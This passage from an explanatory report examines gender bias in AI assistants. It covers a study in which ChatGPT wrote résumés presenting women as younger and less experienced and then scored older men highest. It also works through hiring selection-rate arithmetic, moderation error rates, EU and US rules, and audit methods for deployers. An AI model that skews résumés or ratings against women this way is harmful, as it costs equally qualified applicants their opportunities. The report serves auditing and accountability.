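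Age may matter as much as gender. *AI and Online Images Are Reflecting Flawed Views of Working Women* (Reese, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* by Douglas Guilbeault, Solène Delecourt and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan. They analyzed more than 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women appear younger than men, particularly in high-status and well-paid occupations. Image collections for training AI showed the same pattern. According to Reese, census data show no such general age gap among workers.

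The team then had ChatGPT write more than 34,500 résumés for 54 occupations under typically male or female names. It presented the women as younger and less experienced than the men. When it rated the résumés, it gave older men the highest scores, even when the women's résumés were based on the same information.

This evidence applies most directly to people who ask ChatGPT to draft a résumé and let it fill in the details. It is weaker for screening, because real applicants supply their own work history. If ChatGPT gives women less experience and then rewards experience, part of the gap in ratings comes from how it writes résumés and would not arise if applicants wrote their own. The tested résumés also had no photographs. Still, an employer who used an assistant both to summarize and to rank applications could reproduce part of this effect.

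A human reviewer may not catch a model's error. Bolzoni and Capraro cite experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues in which AI advice made people less willing to say "I don't know", even when the advice was wrong. Bolzoni and Capraro caution that people won't necessarily adopt a model's gender bias, and they call for experiments that test directly whether people do.

### Three hundred fewer women

Suppose an employer uses an assistant to screen 10,000 women and 10,000 men who are equally qualified. It selects 4,700 of the women (47%) and 5,000 of the men (50%). If it had selected women at the same rate as men, 300 more women would have gone on to the next stage.

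US regulators have long used a rule of thumb for such cases, the four-fifths rule. It treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. Here the ratio is

$$\frac{0.47}{0.50} = 0.94,$$

so the employer passes easily. The women's rate could fall to 40%, with 1,000 fewer women selected, before it reached the threshold. Yet chance is not a plausible explanation for the 3-point gap, since its 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 4.4 points. The federal guidelines that set out the rule in 1978 allow for this, because under them a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

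The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose the assistant's ratings follow a bell curve, and women's ratings average a tenth of a standard deviation lower than men's. The same small bias then gives very different results at different cutoffs:

| Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Fewer women per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.0% | 0.92 | 398 |
| 10% | 8.4% | 0.84 | 164 |
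| 1% | 0.76% | 0.76 | 24 |

Only the most selective employer fails the four-fifths rule, even though it rejects fewer women because of the bias than the other employers do. An employer can't tell which row applies from an audit that reports an average gap in ratings. It has to measure selection at the cutoff it uses, and report both the ratio and the number of people affected.

### Moderating pictures

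When an assistant or a detector screens pictures for a platform, the harm is usually a mistaken removal. Riccio and colleagues' 2024 test of public nudity detectors is still the most direct measurement, and it found gaps of no more than about 3 points. More recent evidence, such as the artists' reports in Taylor and colleagues' 2025 study, is less direct.

Small differences in error rates can lead to larger differences in suspension risk when a platform punishes repeated violations. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 0.3% of acceptable pictures of women and 0.2% of acceptable pictures of men, and the platform suspends an account after three removals. If a woman and a man each post 200 acceptable pictures of themselves in a year, and the errors are independent, the woman has about a 2.3% chance of suspension and the man about 0.8%. The filter's error rate is 1.5 times as high for women, but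 their risk of suspension is nearly three times as high.

If the filter repeatedly misclassifies the same body or style of clothing, the errors aren't independent, and a few users will bear most of them. Appeals could reduce the harm, but only for users who know about them and have time to pursue them. OpenAI's tests of forbidden image requests wouldn't reveal any of this.

### Which rules apply

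Hiring has the most specific rules. The EU AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Developers must examine their data for possible bias. Employers who use these systems must monitor them, keep logs, inform applicants and assign competent people to oversee them. The 2024 text set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone it to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so the original date may no longer apply.

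Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that infer emotions in the workplace from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. Asking an assistant to judge from a video interview whether an applicant seems nervous could therefore be illegal, whether or not its answers show a gender gap.

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits sex discrimination in hiring whether a person or a program makes the selection. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes without proof of intent, but applicants can still sue under the statute. New York City also requires a yearly independent bias audit of many automated hiring tools, including a comparison of selection rates by sex. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using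 AI in ways that result in discrimination.

Federal policy on "unbiased" AI calls for truthfulness and ideological neutrality in the language models that federal agencies buy. The policy is set out in an executive order of July 2025 and guidance from the Office of Management and Budget that December. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, as Gemini did in 2024. Neither document limits how differently a model may treat women and men, so a vendor could comply without running a gender audit on pictures.

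The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain content removals and handle complaints. The largest platforms must also assess risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination. No comparable rule covers gender in descriptions for blind users.

### What a deployer should test

An organization that deploys an assistant should test the complete product, including its system prompt, filters and memory settings. Running the same test on the bare model helps locate a problem but can't replace testing the product. The test pictures should resemble those users will submit. Matched pictures that differ only in the face can then show whether apparent gender contributes to a gap in the results.

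Each use needs a different outcome measure. For descriptions, the deployer should separately count wrong gender words, omitted gender words and unfounded guesses, and ask blind users which errors matter most to them. For moderation, human reviewers should identify a set of acceptable pictures so that the platform can compare mistaken removals, suspensions and successful appeals for women and men.

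An employer using an assistant to rate job applicants should first test it without photographs. If the ratings are no less accurate, the employer has no reason to supply them. A résumé can reveal gender without a picture, so the employer should then compare selection rates at its real cutoff, using applications that differ only in name or other signs of gender.

The test has to be large enough to detect a gap that matters. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 47% and 50% at the usual 5% significance level, a deployer needs about 4,350 independent cases of each gender. Matched pairs often need fewer, but repeated questions about the same few photographs don't count as new cases. The deployer should save the date, model version, system prompt and all refusals, and repeat the test whenever the vendor announces an update. Because vendors don't announce every change, the deployer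 should also test a smaller fixed set of pictures on a regular schedule.
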